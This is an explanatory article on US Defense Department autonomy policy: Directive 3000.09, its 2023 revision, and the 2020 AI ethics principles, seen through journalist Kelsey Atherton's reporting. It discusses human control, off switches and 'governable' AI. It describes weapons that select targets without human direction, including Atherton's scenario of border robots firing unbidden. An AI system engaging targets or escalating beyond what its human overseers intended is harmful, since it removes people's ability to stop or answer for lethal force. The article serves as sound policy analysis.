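# Kelsey D. Atherton on Pentagon autonomy policy: Directive 3000.09 and the AI ethics principles

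## The 2012 directive and Atherton's 2018 explainer on autonomous weapons

Directive 3000.09 is the US Defense Department's policy on autonomy in weapons, meaning a weapon's ability to find and attack a target without a person directing each step. The department issued the directive in November 2012, adopted five ethics principles for artificial intelligence in February 2020, and reissued the directive in January 2023. The directive requires designers to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and much of the argument about the policy is about what, if anything, that phrase rules out. The journalist Kelsey D. Atherton has written about autonomous weapons for both general readers and the defense industry.

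Atherton started covering defense technology at Popular Science in February 2013, three months after the directive came out. The magazine's contributor page for Atherton lists drones and other uncrewed robots, communications systems and the nuclear enterprise among their subjects. Atherton worked there full-time until September 2017 and still contributes. They also spent two years as a staff writer at the trade publication C4ISRNET, where they produced the newsletter *Tomorrow Wars*. A byline note on a March 2020 issue also lists Fifth Domain, Defense News and Military Times as outlets for their work. Later work includes their own newsletter, *Wars of Future Past*, and *The International Policy Journal*, published by the Center for International Policy.

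### What the 2012 text covers

Ashton B. Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed the directive on November 21, 2012. An article in War on the Rocks calls it the world's first policy on autonomous weapon systems. The directive, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), assigns responsibility within the department for developing and using autonomous functions in weapons. It also sets guidelines meant to make failures that could lead to an "unintended engagement" rarer and less harmful. An unintended engagement is force that damages people or objects the operators did not mean to target. Possible causes of failure include coding errors, jamming, decoys, enemy tampering with the supply chain and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield".

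The directive does not amount to arms control. The summer before Carter signed it, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had urged the department to "more aggressively use autonomy in military missions", as the Federation of American Scientists noted a week after the signing.

The definitions sort weapons by who selects the target. Once activated, an autonomous weapon system can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Selecting means determining that a target is to be engaged, so a missile that steers itself toward a tank chosen by an operator does not qualify. A "human-supervised" system (the current term is operator-supervised) is an autonomous weapon that lets an operator stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only the individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

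The semi-autonomous class is broader than its name suggests. Software may find and track potential targets, rank the chosen ones, time the shot and guide the weapon to its target, provided that a person decides what to engage. The class also includes "fire and forget" missiles that lock on to a target only after launch. For these, the directive relies on tactics and procedures to make it likely that only the chosen target is in the area the missile's seeker scans when it switches on. Such a missile can count as semi-autonomous even if its seeker cannot tell the chosen tank from the one beside it, because the classification depends on how carefully people fire it.

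A weapon's classification therefore depends on how it is used as well as how it is built. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026) gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can recognize and track targets by themselves, but Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that an operator makes the final decision on each attack. The same drones would be autonomous weapons if the procedure let them attack without that decision.

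The term "specific target group" is also vague, and the 2012 glossary does not define it. The current version gives examples, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, but Just Security describes a case that they do not settle. A brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks across the area, it is hard to say whether a person selected those targets.

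These distinctions matter because they decide how much scrutiny a weapon gets. The 2012 text lets three kinds of weapon go through the ordinary approval process:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which may use lethal force, although those on unmanned platforms must not pick new targets for themselves when they lose communications;
- human-supervised autonomous weapons that defend crewed platforms or bases against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number, as long as they do not select humans as targets;
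- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against equipment.

Anything else needs senior review, the approval of top Pentagon officials before formal development and again before fielding.

The exemption for defensive weapons fits systems that the Navy already had. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that shoots at missiles in the last seconds before they reach a ship. Aegis ties a warship's radar to its interceptor missiles. Once the crew turns on the automatic setting, either system can detect an incoming missile and fire without anyone approving the shot. This is autonomous fire by the directive's definition, but it is exempt from senior review because the job is local defense, the target is not a person and the crew can stop the shooting.

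The directive does not apply to systems for cyberspace operations, unarmed drones, mines, unexploded ordnance, unguided munitions or munitions that an operator guides by hand.

### Human judgment, and the directive's legal standing

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" governs the design of both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. It names commanders as well as operators, so a commander who sends an autonomous weapon into an area may already have exercised the required judgment, even if nobody approves the individual shots. The 2012 text doesn't use the phrase "human in the loop", meaning that a person must approve each engagement. It also doesn't define "appropriate", whose meaning is still in dispute.

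The directive supplements the phrase with more concrete requirements. A weapon must work against an enemy who adapts. It must finish an engagement in the time its commander intended or, if it can't, stop or request human input. Trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions on and off. Anyone who authorizes, directs or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war and the applicable rules of engagement.

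People have nonetheless read the policy in opposite ways. According to War on the Rocks, advocacy groups seemed to think that the Pentagon was stockpiling killer robots, while many inside the Pentagon believed that the directive prohibited autonomous weapons. Both were wrong. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon's director of emerging capabilities policy, told reporters in January 2023 that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). The confusion continued in 2026, when a department official cited the directive as a guarantee that a human operator has always been in the loop, in a statement to NOTUS for *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

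The directive is internal policy. It binds the armed services, commands and agencies of the Defense Department because the department's leaders issued it, and those leaders can rewrite or cancel it without a vote in Congress. Under the 2012 text, the deputy secretary can also waive the senior review requirements, except the legal review, in cases of urgent military need.

Horowitz attributed the 2023 reissue to bureaucratic timing, since the department must reissue, update or cancel its directives every ten years. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, ordered the secretary to issue an update within 90 days and to review the policy annually. A statute would be harder to change, and NOTUS reported that the Senate's draft of the annual defense bill would write some of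 the directive's testing rules into law.

### Atherton's border scenario

In November 2018 The New York Times Magazine published an explainer by Atherton, *Are Killer Robots the Future of War?* It opens with an invented incident on the border between Estonia and Russia. Two patrols approach each other in the snow, each with a tracked robot that carries a machine gun and an optical system for identifying threats. An Estonian soldier trips and accidentally fires his rifle. The Russian robot interprets the shots as an attack. In less than a second both robots turn their guns on the soldiers opposite and fire, leaving a dozen people dead or injured, and each country can blame the other.

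In Atherton's scenario, robots from two armies exchange fire without anyone deciding to shoot or any machine breaking down. This is an awkward case for the 2012 directive, which is built around failures. Its glossary defines a failure as a loss of intended function or an inability to perform as designed, and a robot that answers gunfire with gunfire may be performing exactly as designed. The directive's testing rules come closest to addressing the problem, since they call for analysis of "unanticipated emergent behavior" in complex environments. Supervision would not help much because an operator cannot use a stop button in under a second. An American robot of this kind would at least need senior review, because it selects humans as targets, but the directive would not apply to the other army's robot.

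Atherton then describes a real machine, THeMIS, a small tracked vehicle built by the Estonian company Milrem Robotics. It can carry a machine-gun turret, with cameras and software that let the turret follow people or objects. A human controls it, and Milrem insists that this will remain so. Atherton argues that the components for a robot that identifies and targets likely combatants "all on its own" already exist. If that is right, software and Milrem's promise are what separate THeMIS from the robots on the border. Atherton mentions no Pentagon rule in the explainer's opening. The safeguard described there is human control, which lasts as long as the people who build and buy the machine want it to.

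Atherton writes that humans have always made the decision to use lethal weapons against combatants, but that this "may soon change". Atherton also reports that Britain and Israel already use missiles and drones that can seek out and attack a radar, vehicle or ship without a human command triggering the immediate decision to fire. The two statements can be reconciled if attacking equipment is treated as different from attacking people. The directive's exemption for defensive weapons makes a similar distinction, but it is imperfect because ships and vehicles usually have people in them.

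Atherton also lists the United States among the countries working on autonomous platforms. One American program at the time was CODE (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment), run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. According to DARPA's *CODE* page, a group of drones would recommend joint actions to a single supervisor, who would approve or reject them. The drones also had to keep working when an enemy jammed their communications. Four days after the explainer appeared, DARPA published *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018), an account of tests in Arizona in which the drones adapted to unexpected threats. When communications failed, they pursued the mission's objectives "without live human direction", according to Shephard Media's *CODE demos autonomy and collaboration*.

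Under the 2012 directive, a semi-autonomous drone that loses contact with its operator may continue toward a target that a person has already chosen, but it may not choose a new one. A drone designed to choose a new target would be an autonomous weapon and would need senior review once it moved from laboratory research to formal development.

### The Harpy and the case for human approval

Atherton returned to the subject in a 2021 essay for Brookings, *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare*. A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area looking for a target and destroys it by crashing into it. Atherton takes a definition from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*, which treats loitering munitions as fully autonomous weapons that search for, choose and attack targets with no chance for a human to intervene. Scharre is a former Army Ranger who, according to the Carnegie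 Council's *Army of None* (2018), helped create the US military's guidelines on autonomous weapons.

The essay compares two weapons that attack air-defense sites. The HARM missile flies about 55 miles in about four and a half minutes, while the Israeli Harpy can search for two and a half hours and cover more than 300 miles. Because of this difference in time, someone firing a HARM can have a particular radar in mind and good reason to expect the missile to reach it, while someone launching a Harpy relies on it to find a suitable target. Just Security describes the Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, as arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. An American equivalent would fit none of the three exemptions, since it attacks with explosives and does not defend a base or a ship.

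However, Scharre's definition does not fit everything called a loitering munition. The Brookings essay also counts the American Switchblade as one, but operators largely piloted earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 until the final dive. Only some loitering munitions are autonomous in the directive's terms.

Atherton likens the radar-hunting kind to an airborne mine, an explosive that waits for something to match what its sensors can detect. The comparison is apt, and it reveals an oddity in the 2012 policy, which covers weapons like the Harpy but not mines. Atherton points out that a pressure-sensitive landmine cannot tell a soldier from a farmer, and that an algorithm that turns sensor data into attacks risks the same mistake. Using such weapons against radars is a matter of hardware destroying hardware, but using them against people, Atherton writes, becomes "a profound question of responsibility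 and the laws of war".

That may already have happened in March 2020, when drones, possibly including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, attacked a convoy of Khalifa Haftar's forces in Libya. Atherton wrote that it was hard to say definitively whether a robot had made the decision to kill, and the Kargu-2's manufacturer disputes that the weapon was fully autonomous. But in a statement that Atherton quotes, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on such weapons, declared that technology for targeting people without "meaningful human control" was already in unregulated use. The campaigners' standard of meaningful human control is stricter than the directive's because it would have people decide on targets and on each use of force.

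Atherton distrusts autonomous weapons mainly because they can make errors. A camera can work poorly in bad weather, its software can confuse people with trees, and the program that steers the weapon can miscalculate a distance. Enemies can also cause errors deliberately. Atherton cites a 2020 demonstration in which researchers at the security company McAfee put a little tape on a 35 mph sign and caused a Tesla in self-driving mode to speed up to 85. Testing can remove some of these faults, but Atherton argues that no autonomous system can account for every possible error, because conditions in war change so abruptly. This is a problem for the 2012 directive, which relies heavily on realistic testing and on retesting after each software change.

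Atherton accepts that a weapon that needs no radio link still works when the enemy jams the radio, which is the argument for delegation. They single out two remedies from a report by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, a full or partial moratorium and direct human control. They consider a ban "a steep task", given how many countries already own loitering munitions. Human control would let a soldier approve or refuse each target, but it would undermine the weapon where communications fail, which is where it would be most useful. The directive imposes that disadvantage on semi-autonomous weapons carried by drones, which may not pick new targets after losing contact. It leaves the choice for autonomous weapons outside its exemptions to the officials who conduct the senior review.

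## The AI ethics principles, from the 2019 hearings to adoption in 2020

Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons. In 2018 the Pentagon asked the Defense Innovation Board, an outside committee of technology executives and academics, to draft ethics principles for all its artificial intelligence, from drone video analysis to personnel decisions. On April 25, 2019, the board listened to members of the public for nearly two hours at Stanford University. Atherton reported on the session the next day for C4ISRNET (2019).

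Charles A. Allen, the Defense Department's deputy general counsel for international affairs, spoke first. He reviewed the 2012 directive, stressing how often it requires compliance with the law of war. He then argued that the law applies to the whole action that the AI supports, so if software helps with an attack, the rules for attacks apply. He also said the military must still follow the law's general principles when it uses AI, including distinction (the duty to tell fighters from civilians) and proportionality (the ban on excessive harm). Finally, he argued that the military could use AI specifically to protect civilians, because weapons that recognize targets automatically could strike more accurately. He compared this to the lives self-driving cars might save, an analogy Atherton thought had "some deep limitations".

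The claim about protecting civilians is the boldest of the three, since the other two only hold AI to rules that soldiers must already follow. Allen also repeated a position the United States had taken at weapons talks in Geneva, that using a technology is more ethical than refraining if it advances universal values, which implies that a refusal to build military AI needs a moral defense.

### The replies at Stanford

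Marta Kosmyna of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots answered that international law also requires individual human responsibility. She said autonomous weapons create an "accountability gap" because it is unclear whether the programmer, the commander or the machine would be responsible for what they do. She asked whether commanders would be willing and able to understand how an algorithm reaches its conclusions. She also said that semi-autonomous weapons could deliver the accuracy and saved lives that advocates of full autonomy promise. That point is hard to counter with Allen's argument, because software that recognizes targets can just as well advise a person who then decides. Full autonomy has military advantages when communications are jammed or a defense must react in a split second, but these do little for civilians.

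The Defense Innovation Board described layers of responsibility that October in the supporting document to its *AI Principles*. The people who design, buy and test a system answer for that work, and commanders and operators answer for using it. After the fighting, individuals can be punished under military justice, and the United States itself can be held responsible under international law. A commander's decision to use a system has to be voluntary, intentional and informed. Kosmyna had doubted that commanders could be that informed, and the board partly agreed, saying that people may find it harder to judge when a system is failing as systems rely more on machine learning. It also warned that contractors may take more risks when the government shields them from liability.

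Amanda Askell, a research scientist at OpenAI, worried about failures that nobody foresees. She imagined a navigation system that meets conditions unlike any it has processed and sends vehicles into foreign territory, which could start an unintended conflict. Atherton asked whether the other country would see a military threat or a computer error. Their Estonian border scenario from the year before had raised much the same problem. Askell's example involves no weapon that selects a target, so Directive 3000.09 would not obviously apply. Allen's legal principles would not help much either, because they guide people's decisions and nobody in the example decides to cross the border.

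Askell wanted policymakers to work closely with the people who build the technology rather than rely on imperfect checks. But she saw "a fairly large intellectual divide" between AI researchers and defense experts, according to VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics*. At the same session, Stanford professor Herb Lin suggested that military AI should report how confident it is in its conclusions. The board's supporting document contains a similar idea, that a high-risk system should detect when it has left the conditions it was built for, then ask a human for guidance or stop.

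### Accuracy and the choice of target

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Lancaster University who studies technology, questioned what Allen meant by accuracy. She said it is harder than ever to tell who is a combatant in irregular warfare. She asked the board to distinguish between an AI-enabled weapon that fires a bullet more precisely and an AI that correctly identifies the person it shoots as a lawful combatant.

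Atherton then made the point themselves, writing that decades of experience with precision weapons show that a weapon's accuracy "is a distinct question from the information that went into choosing" whom to fire on. The C4ISRNET report gives no example, but arithmetic supports the claim. Suppose a weapon hits the person it is aimed at 90 percent of the time, and that person is a lawful target 70 percent of the time. Out of 100 shots, 63 hit a lawful target and 27 hit someone the shooter should not have chosen. If engineers raise the accuracy to 99 percent and nothing else changes, about 69 shots hit a lawful target and about 30 hit the wrong person. The more accurate weapon misses less often, which is good for bystanders, but it kills more people chosen by mistake.

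The separation is clearest when people pick the target and the weapon only has to reach it. In an autonomous weapon the same software may do both, and a recognition error is then an error about whom to attack. In an aside on civilian AI that also applies to these weapons, Atherton wrote that systems for recognizing people suffer from "quite possibly intractable category errors". A better guidance system would not fix those errors.

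Allen's argument about protecting civilians contains two claims. The first is that automatic target recognition makes strikes more accurate, but by Atherton's distinction, accuracy does little to protect civilians unless the choice of target is sound. The second is about Project Maven, a Pentagon program that uses AI to identify objects in drone video. Allen said Maven would let analysts search more data and identify civilians better, which would directly affect the information behind a strike. Atherton's point does not refute this claim, but supporting it would require evidence that Maven helps analysts identify civilians, not just objects. Finding a rifle or a truck in a video does not establish that the man beside it belongs to an armed group. Faster analysis could help analysts catch mistakes, but it could also just give them more people to target.

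Later events give Allen's argument limited support. Katrina Manson, who wrote a book on Maven, told The Wire China that the project "ultimately became an AI targeting effort" and that some of its founders had always had this in mind. A 2026 article in Just Security describes AI for civilian protection as "de-prioritized and underfunded" compared with AI for speed and lethality. Neither source measures whether Maven has reduced civilian deaths, so the humanitarian claim could still be true. But protecting civilians has evidently been a lower priority than Allen's presentation suggested.

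### Project Maven and the drafting of the principles

Maven is also the reason the board was at Stanford. Atherton had covered the program in the summer of 2018, in C4ISRNET's *Targeting the future of the DoD’s controversial Project Maven initiative*. The Pentagon set up Maven in April 2017 because drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch. Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the program, expected the software to let analysts process two or three times as much. He said that AI would not be selecting targets in combat "any time soon". Google's role became public in March 2018. Nearly a dozen employees resigned and thousands signed a petition, and the company then announced that it would let the contract lapse in 2019.

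In their 2018 article, Atherton focused on how hard it is to tell what software is for from the software itself. The same image analysis could warn a patrol of an ambush or help time an attack by showing when an enemy camp has too few guards. Google had just promised not to build AI for weapons, but Atherton pointed out that the code would be identical in both cases. They concluded that assurances about values might not win over programmers, and that the Pentagon "may have to find ways to transparently prove it".

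The board's director, Joshua Marcuse, said that work on the ethics principles began in July 2018 on the orders of Defense Secretary James Mattis (ExecutiveGov, 2018). In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines* (2019), Michael Klare, an arms control specialist and one of the experts the board consulted, describes the study as a response to the Google revolt. He writes that Pentagon leaders needed Silicon Valley's talent and feared more resistance. When the department adopted the principles, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who directed its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, similarly said that they were helping to regain the industry's support. Atherton does not appear to have written about Mattis's request, the board's vote or the adoption.

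The board, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, spent 15 months on the study. It planned three public sessions but held only two, at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, because a government shutdown prevented it from publishing the required notice for one at Harvard. It also held closed roundtables, whose participants included Kosmyna and Suchman, and collected almost 200 pages of public comments. More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilians scrutinized a draft. In a classified session, the board tested the principles against intelligence about AI in warfare.

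On October 31, 2019, the board met at Georgetown University and unanimously approved five principles, according to the Department of Defense's *Defense Innovation Board Recommends AI Ethical Guidelines* (2019). Under these principles, AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. The board used "equitable" instead of "fair" because the military wants an unfair advantage over its enemies.

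Most of the debate before the vote was about what the Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) call the "off switch question". The draft "governable" principle called for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that misbehave. Klare reports that some members thought this left too much to chance, and the board changed the text to call for "human or automated" disengagement or deactivation. The board did not require that people always be able to shut a system down. The supporting document explains that the military already uses weapons without AI that nobody can call back after a certain point, and that "setting a higher bar for AI systems could constrain the Department".

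### What changed before adoption

Defense Secretary Mark Esper ordered the adoption of the principles, and the department announced it on February 24, 2020. The official text, in the Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020), keeps the five headings but differs from the recommendations in the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*. The main changes to "responsible" and "governable" were these:

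| Principle and subject | Defense Innovation Board, October 2019 | Department of Defense, February 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible: who exercises judgment | "Human beings should exercise appropriate levels of judgment" | "DOD personnel will exercise appropriate levels of judgment and care" |
| Responsible: for what | "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" | "development, deployment and use" |
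| Governable: what systems must detect and avoid | "unintended harm or disruption" | "unintended consequences" |
| Governable: means of stopping a system | "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" | "the ability to disengage or deactivate" |
| Governable: when to stop it | "unintended escalatory or other behavior" | "unintended behavior" |

Navy Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that Shanahan attributed most of the changes to lawyers and said they had kept "the spirit and intent" of the recommendations.

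The new wording is firmer in places, replacing "should" with "will" and adding "care". But it no longer expressly makes the department's personnel responsible for outcomes, which is where Kosmyna saw the accountability gap. They might accept responsibility for deploying a system properly and still deny responsibility for whom it killed. The change from "human beings" to "DOD personnel" also seems to leave out a contractor's engineers, such as the Google employees whose work on Maven started the argument.

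The lawyers deleted "human or automated" from the "governable" principle, which undid the amendment that board members had insisted on and returned the text to something close to the draft. The deletion removed the principle's only mention of a human, but it matters less than it appears to, because the board's version had not guaranteed a human off switch either. An automatic cutoff would have satisfied it. The removal of "escalatory" may matter more. The board had worried that AI systems could react to an adversary's systems too quickly for leaders to find a way out of a crisis, and the adopted text no longer mentions that danger.

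The lawyers' other edits strengthened some principles and weakened others. Shanahan pointed out that the "traceable" principle now requires all "relevant personnel" to have an appropriate understanding of AI, while the board had mentioned only technical experts. Under "equitable", the department promises to "minimize" unintended bias rather than avoid it. Under "reliable", testing covers "effectiveness" instead of "robustness", which is a system's ability to cope with unfamiliar conditions. Askell had described AI's weakness in such conditions at Stanford.

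### Criticism and the Pentagon's reply

Both versions of the "responsible" principle use the phrase "appropriate levels", which the board took from the 2012 directive and defended as a standard worth keeping. Suchman objected to the phrase when the department adopted the principles. "I worry that the principles are a bit of an ethics-washing project", she said in a report carried by PBS, adding that "appropriate" was open to many interpretations. Shanahan replied that the principles were broad on purpose, because specific restrictions could become outdated and constrain soldiers.

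His reply explains why the principles do not list permitted and forbidden technologies, but not why they set no minimum that would survive changes in technology, such as a requirement that a named person answer for each system's use. The board wrote openly that it did not design the principles to "restrict the Department's capabilities". Still, the drafting record does not quite support the term "ethics-washing", which suggests that the exercise was only for show. The board consulted its critics, including Suchman, and its members argued in public over the off switch.

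The rules for putting the principles into practice could still have given them force. When the board published its recommendations, CNAS's *Preparing the Military for a Role on an Artificial Intelligence Battlefield* (2019) called adoption and implementation "the real challenge". The board had asked for a senior steering committee and a ranking of AI uses by ethical, safety and legal risk, with more scrutiny for the riskier ones.

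In February 2020, officials said that the department would not field AI that failed to meet the principles, according to Nextgov's *DOD releases first AI ethics principles*, but they admitted that they had not yet defined responsible AI. A steering group would write guidance on buying, testing and training, though the officials would not say who was in it. For contractors, Shanahan proposed "non-obligatory language in contracts" asking how they planned to follow the principles. "I'm not suggesting enforcement at the beginning of it," he said. A company could therefore give a poor answer without breaching its contract. The weapons directive did not mention the principles until the department reissued it in 2023.

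## The 2023 revision of Directive 3000.09

No known article by Atherton covers the revision of January 25, 2023, although the new text is directly relevant to the loitering munitions they had written about in 2021. Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks approved the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced the 2012 directive. The department had reissued the 2012 directive in 2017 without substantive changes, according to Human Rights Watch, a co-founder of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

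The 2023 revision kept the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" word for word. In his line-by-line commentary, *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023) writes that changing this phrase would have been "very significant" because it is central to the American position in talks at the United Nations. Scharre led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, so he knows the text well but is not impartial about it. Most of the new material concerns procedure: which weapons need senior review, what the reviewers check, and when a modified weapon must be reviewed again.

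### Changes in wording

The 2023 revision reprints the AI ethics principles the department adopted in 2020 and requires any AI in autonomous or semi-autonomous weapons to be consistent with them. Scharre notes that it was previously unclear how the directive and the principles related. The revision also assigns the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and AI officer to turn the principles into "concrete, testable requirements", which officials had not done in 2020.

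One new design rule, which follows the "traceable" principle, requires weapons to use "appropriate" technologies and data sources that the relevant personnel can audit and explain. Scharre connects this to deep learning, the technique behind most recent AI, whose results are often hard to explain. The word "appropriate" makes the rule about as flexible as the standard for human judgment.

Five days after the revision took effect, a Pentagon official explained some of the smaller edits at a briefing for civil society groups. Human Rights Watch took notes but does not name the official. Someone asked about the change from "shall" to "will", which could turn an obligation into a prediction. The official said the change was not intentional and only followed the department's style guide, which tells writers not to use "shall". This explanation is convincing because the revised text still says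 that weapons subject to senior review "must be approved".

The revision also dropped "human" before "operator" in the definition of an autonomous weapon system. Human Rights Watch reports no explanation from the Pentagon, but the edit seems harmless because the new glossary defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which excludes software.

The removal of the word "control" from several passages is more contentious. The 2012 text called for weapons robust enough to minimize failures that could lead to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", words the new text omits. The official said that the department wanted technical accuracy and that people had been asking how control differed from judgment. Human Rights Watch prefers "control" because it covers the physical ability to stop a weapon as well as the decision to do so, and it points out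 that American diplomats have repeatedly objected to the word. But the deletion of the phrase about unauthorized parties is poor evidence of a retreat, because the old sentence was about outsiders taking over a weapon, and the new directive still requires protection against them.

Human Rights Watch and Scharre agree that another edit weakened the text. The 2012 directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, while the 2023 version requires them to "provide sufficient confidence" of it. The new wording is more realistic about what testing can do, as Atherton's 2021 doubts about testing suggest, but it leaves officials to decide how much confidence is sufficient. The directive calls for research to establish minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, which Scharre expects will help them decide.

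The revision also changed the definition of an unintended engagement, which used to cover force "resulting in damage to" people or objects that operators did not mean to target and now covers force "against" them. Human Rights Watch worries that the new wording leaves out indirect harm, such as the effect on civilians when a weapon damages infrastructure they depend on. The official said that the department meant to broaden the definition. The definition still includes "unacceptable levels of collateral damage", which answers part of the objection.

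### Which weapons need senior review

A new one-page flowchart helps officials work out whether a weapon needs senior review. By default, every autonomous weapon system does, unless an exemption applies or an earlier approval covers it. The revision kept the 2012 exemptions in altered form and added another.

Semi-autonomous weapons are now exempt from review only if they have no mode meant for autonomous operation, so a manufacturer cannot avoid review by saying that operators will usually pick the targets.

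The 2023 revision widened the exemption for defensive weapons. Under the 2012 text, as Scharre explains, an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system had to be in the same place as the people it protected, where someone could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text also allows "networked defense", in which the weapon can be somewhere else. The other conditions, supervision and a ban on targeting people, remain.

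The added exemption covers operator-supervised weapons that defend drones and robotic ships. Scharre writes that the department could now put a system like Aegis on an uncrewed vessel without special approval, which the old directive would have required. He also notes that this exemption is not limited to local defense against fast or massed attacks, as the one for crewed ships still is. Read literally, it might cover a weapon that flies ahead of a robotic ship and destroys missile launchers on the coast.

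The fourth exemption, for non-lethal and non-kinetic force against equipment, is much as it was.

Other changes make it harder for a weapon to miss review by accident. The department's purchasing rules must require a written record of why a weapon is exempt, both before development and before fielding. Scharre compares this to adding a box to check, since nothing in the purchasing process had previously forced anyone to consider whether a weapon needed review.

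A weapon that has passed review needs another review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ "substantially" from those officials approved. Scharre calls this addition "particularly consequential". Human Rights Watch connects the revised rules to a criticism that early armed drones escaped proper review because the military had first fielded them unarmed, for surveillance.

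The directive does not define how large a difference is substantial. A military service that is unsure can ask the new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group. The department created the group to support the reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Its members come from the offices for policy, acquisition, research, testing, AI and legal affairs, and from the Joint Staff, and all must be federal employees or active-duty service members. The group gives this advice only on request, and Human Rights Watch says it is still unclear who is responsible for deciding that a weapon needs review.

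### The two approvals and the waiver

A service that needs approval sends its request to the under secretary of defense for policy. Three officials must then approve the weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering.

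The directive lists what the officials must "verify" each time:

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it | The weapon, its controls, doctrine and training have demonstrably allowed it |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the limits that commanders and operators intend | No separate item |
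| Risk to non-targets | The design and the plan for using the weapon account for it | No separate item |
| Failures and tampering | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, and someone monitors for changes that could cause failures |
| Testing | Plans exist for realistic tests | Tests assess performance in realistic conditions and show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
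| Operators | No separate item | They have adequate training and controls they can readily understand |
| AI ethics principles | Plans exist to follow them | Use of the AI will be consistent with them |
| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed a full review |

The limit on area is new, because the 2012 text limited only time. Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". However, the directive sets no maximum for either, so a weapon could search a very large area for a whole day if its commander intended that and the reviewers accepted it.

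The first approval comes fairly late. For major programs, formal development starts at a purchasing decision called Milestone B, and for others it starts after the preliminary design review. By then engineers have probably settled much of how the weapon finds and chooses targets. Senior officials can still reject the weapon, in which case the flowchart's instruction is "Do not develop or field the system."

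In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials involved in the two approvals may ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive them. The directive does not define urgent need, set an expiry date for waivers or require the department to disclose them. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The revision drops that restriction, although a separate section still requires the services to conduct legal reviews of the weapons they buy.

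### A loitering munition in three designs

Suppose the Army wants a loitering munition with a camera, an explosive warhead and software that recognizes military vehicles. Whether it needs senior review depends on what the Army intends it to do.

In one design, the drone circles and sends video to an operator, who picks out a truck, and the drone then steers itself into it. This drone is a semi-autonomous weapon system and needs no senior review, even if the software spotted the truck and suggested it. But if the manufacturer adds a mode that lets the drone choose a target when the enemy jams its radio, that version is an autonomous weapon and the Army needs approval to develop it. Commanders in the field may not add such a mode on their own.

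Now suppose the Army keeps the drones in the air near a base to destroy incoming attack drones. The Army's drones select targets themselves while a soldier watches and can call off an attack. This version is autonomous but exempt, because a soldier supervises it, it attacks only equipment, and it protects an occupied base from attacks that leave little time to react. Under the 2023 text, the drones would still be exempt if they flew from another site. The Army would need approval to have them attack soldiers climbing the fence, and probably also to send them after the trucks that launch the enemy's drones, since that is hard to describe as local defense.

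In the last design, an operator sends the drone to search an area and destroy any tank of a certain model. This design needs both approvals. Choosing the model does not count as selecting the targets, because under the Department of Defense's new glossary a particular model of tank is not a "specific target group". A stop button would not exempt the drone, because the exemption for supervised weapons covers only those that defend something. If the officials approved the drone for destroying tanks in a desert and the Army later wanted to use it against supply trucks in a city, the Army would almost certainly need approval again.

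The tank hunter is the closest of these designs to the Harpy, which Atherton had likened to an airborne mine. Russia may already have a similar weapon, the V2U, which it deployed in February 2025, according to Just Security. Ukrainian intelligence called the V2U an autonomous loitering munition. It can operate without a radio link and reportedly uses AI to select targets.

### Reactions in 2023

Horowitz, whose office handled the revision, described it to reporters as "relatively minor clarifications and refinements", according to Breaking Defense. Lauren Kahn (2023), in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons*, also thought it brought clarity rather than substantial change. Defense One's *When May a Robot Kill?* (2023) described the biggest change as a clearer statement that the military can build and deploy autonomous weapons, with a lot of oversight.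 In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) attributed the revision to advances in AI, the war in Ukraine and misunderstanding of the policy inside and outside the Pentagon, as well as the ten-year deadline.

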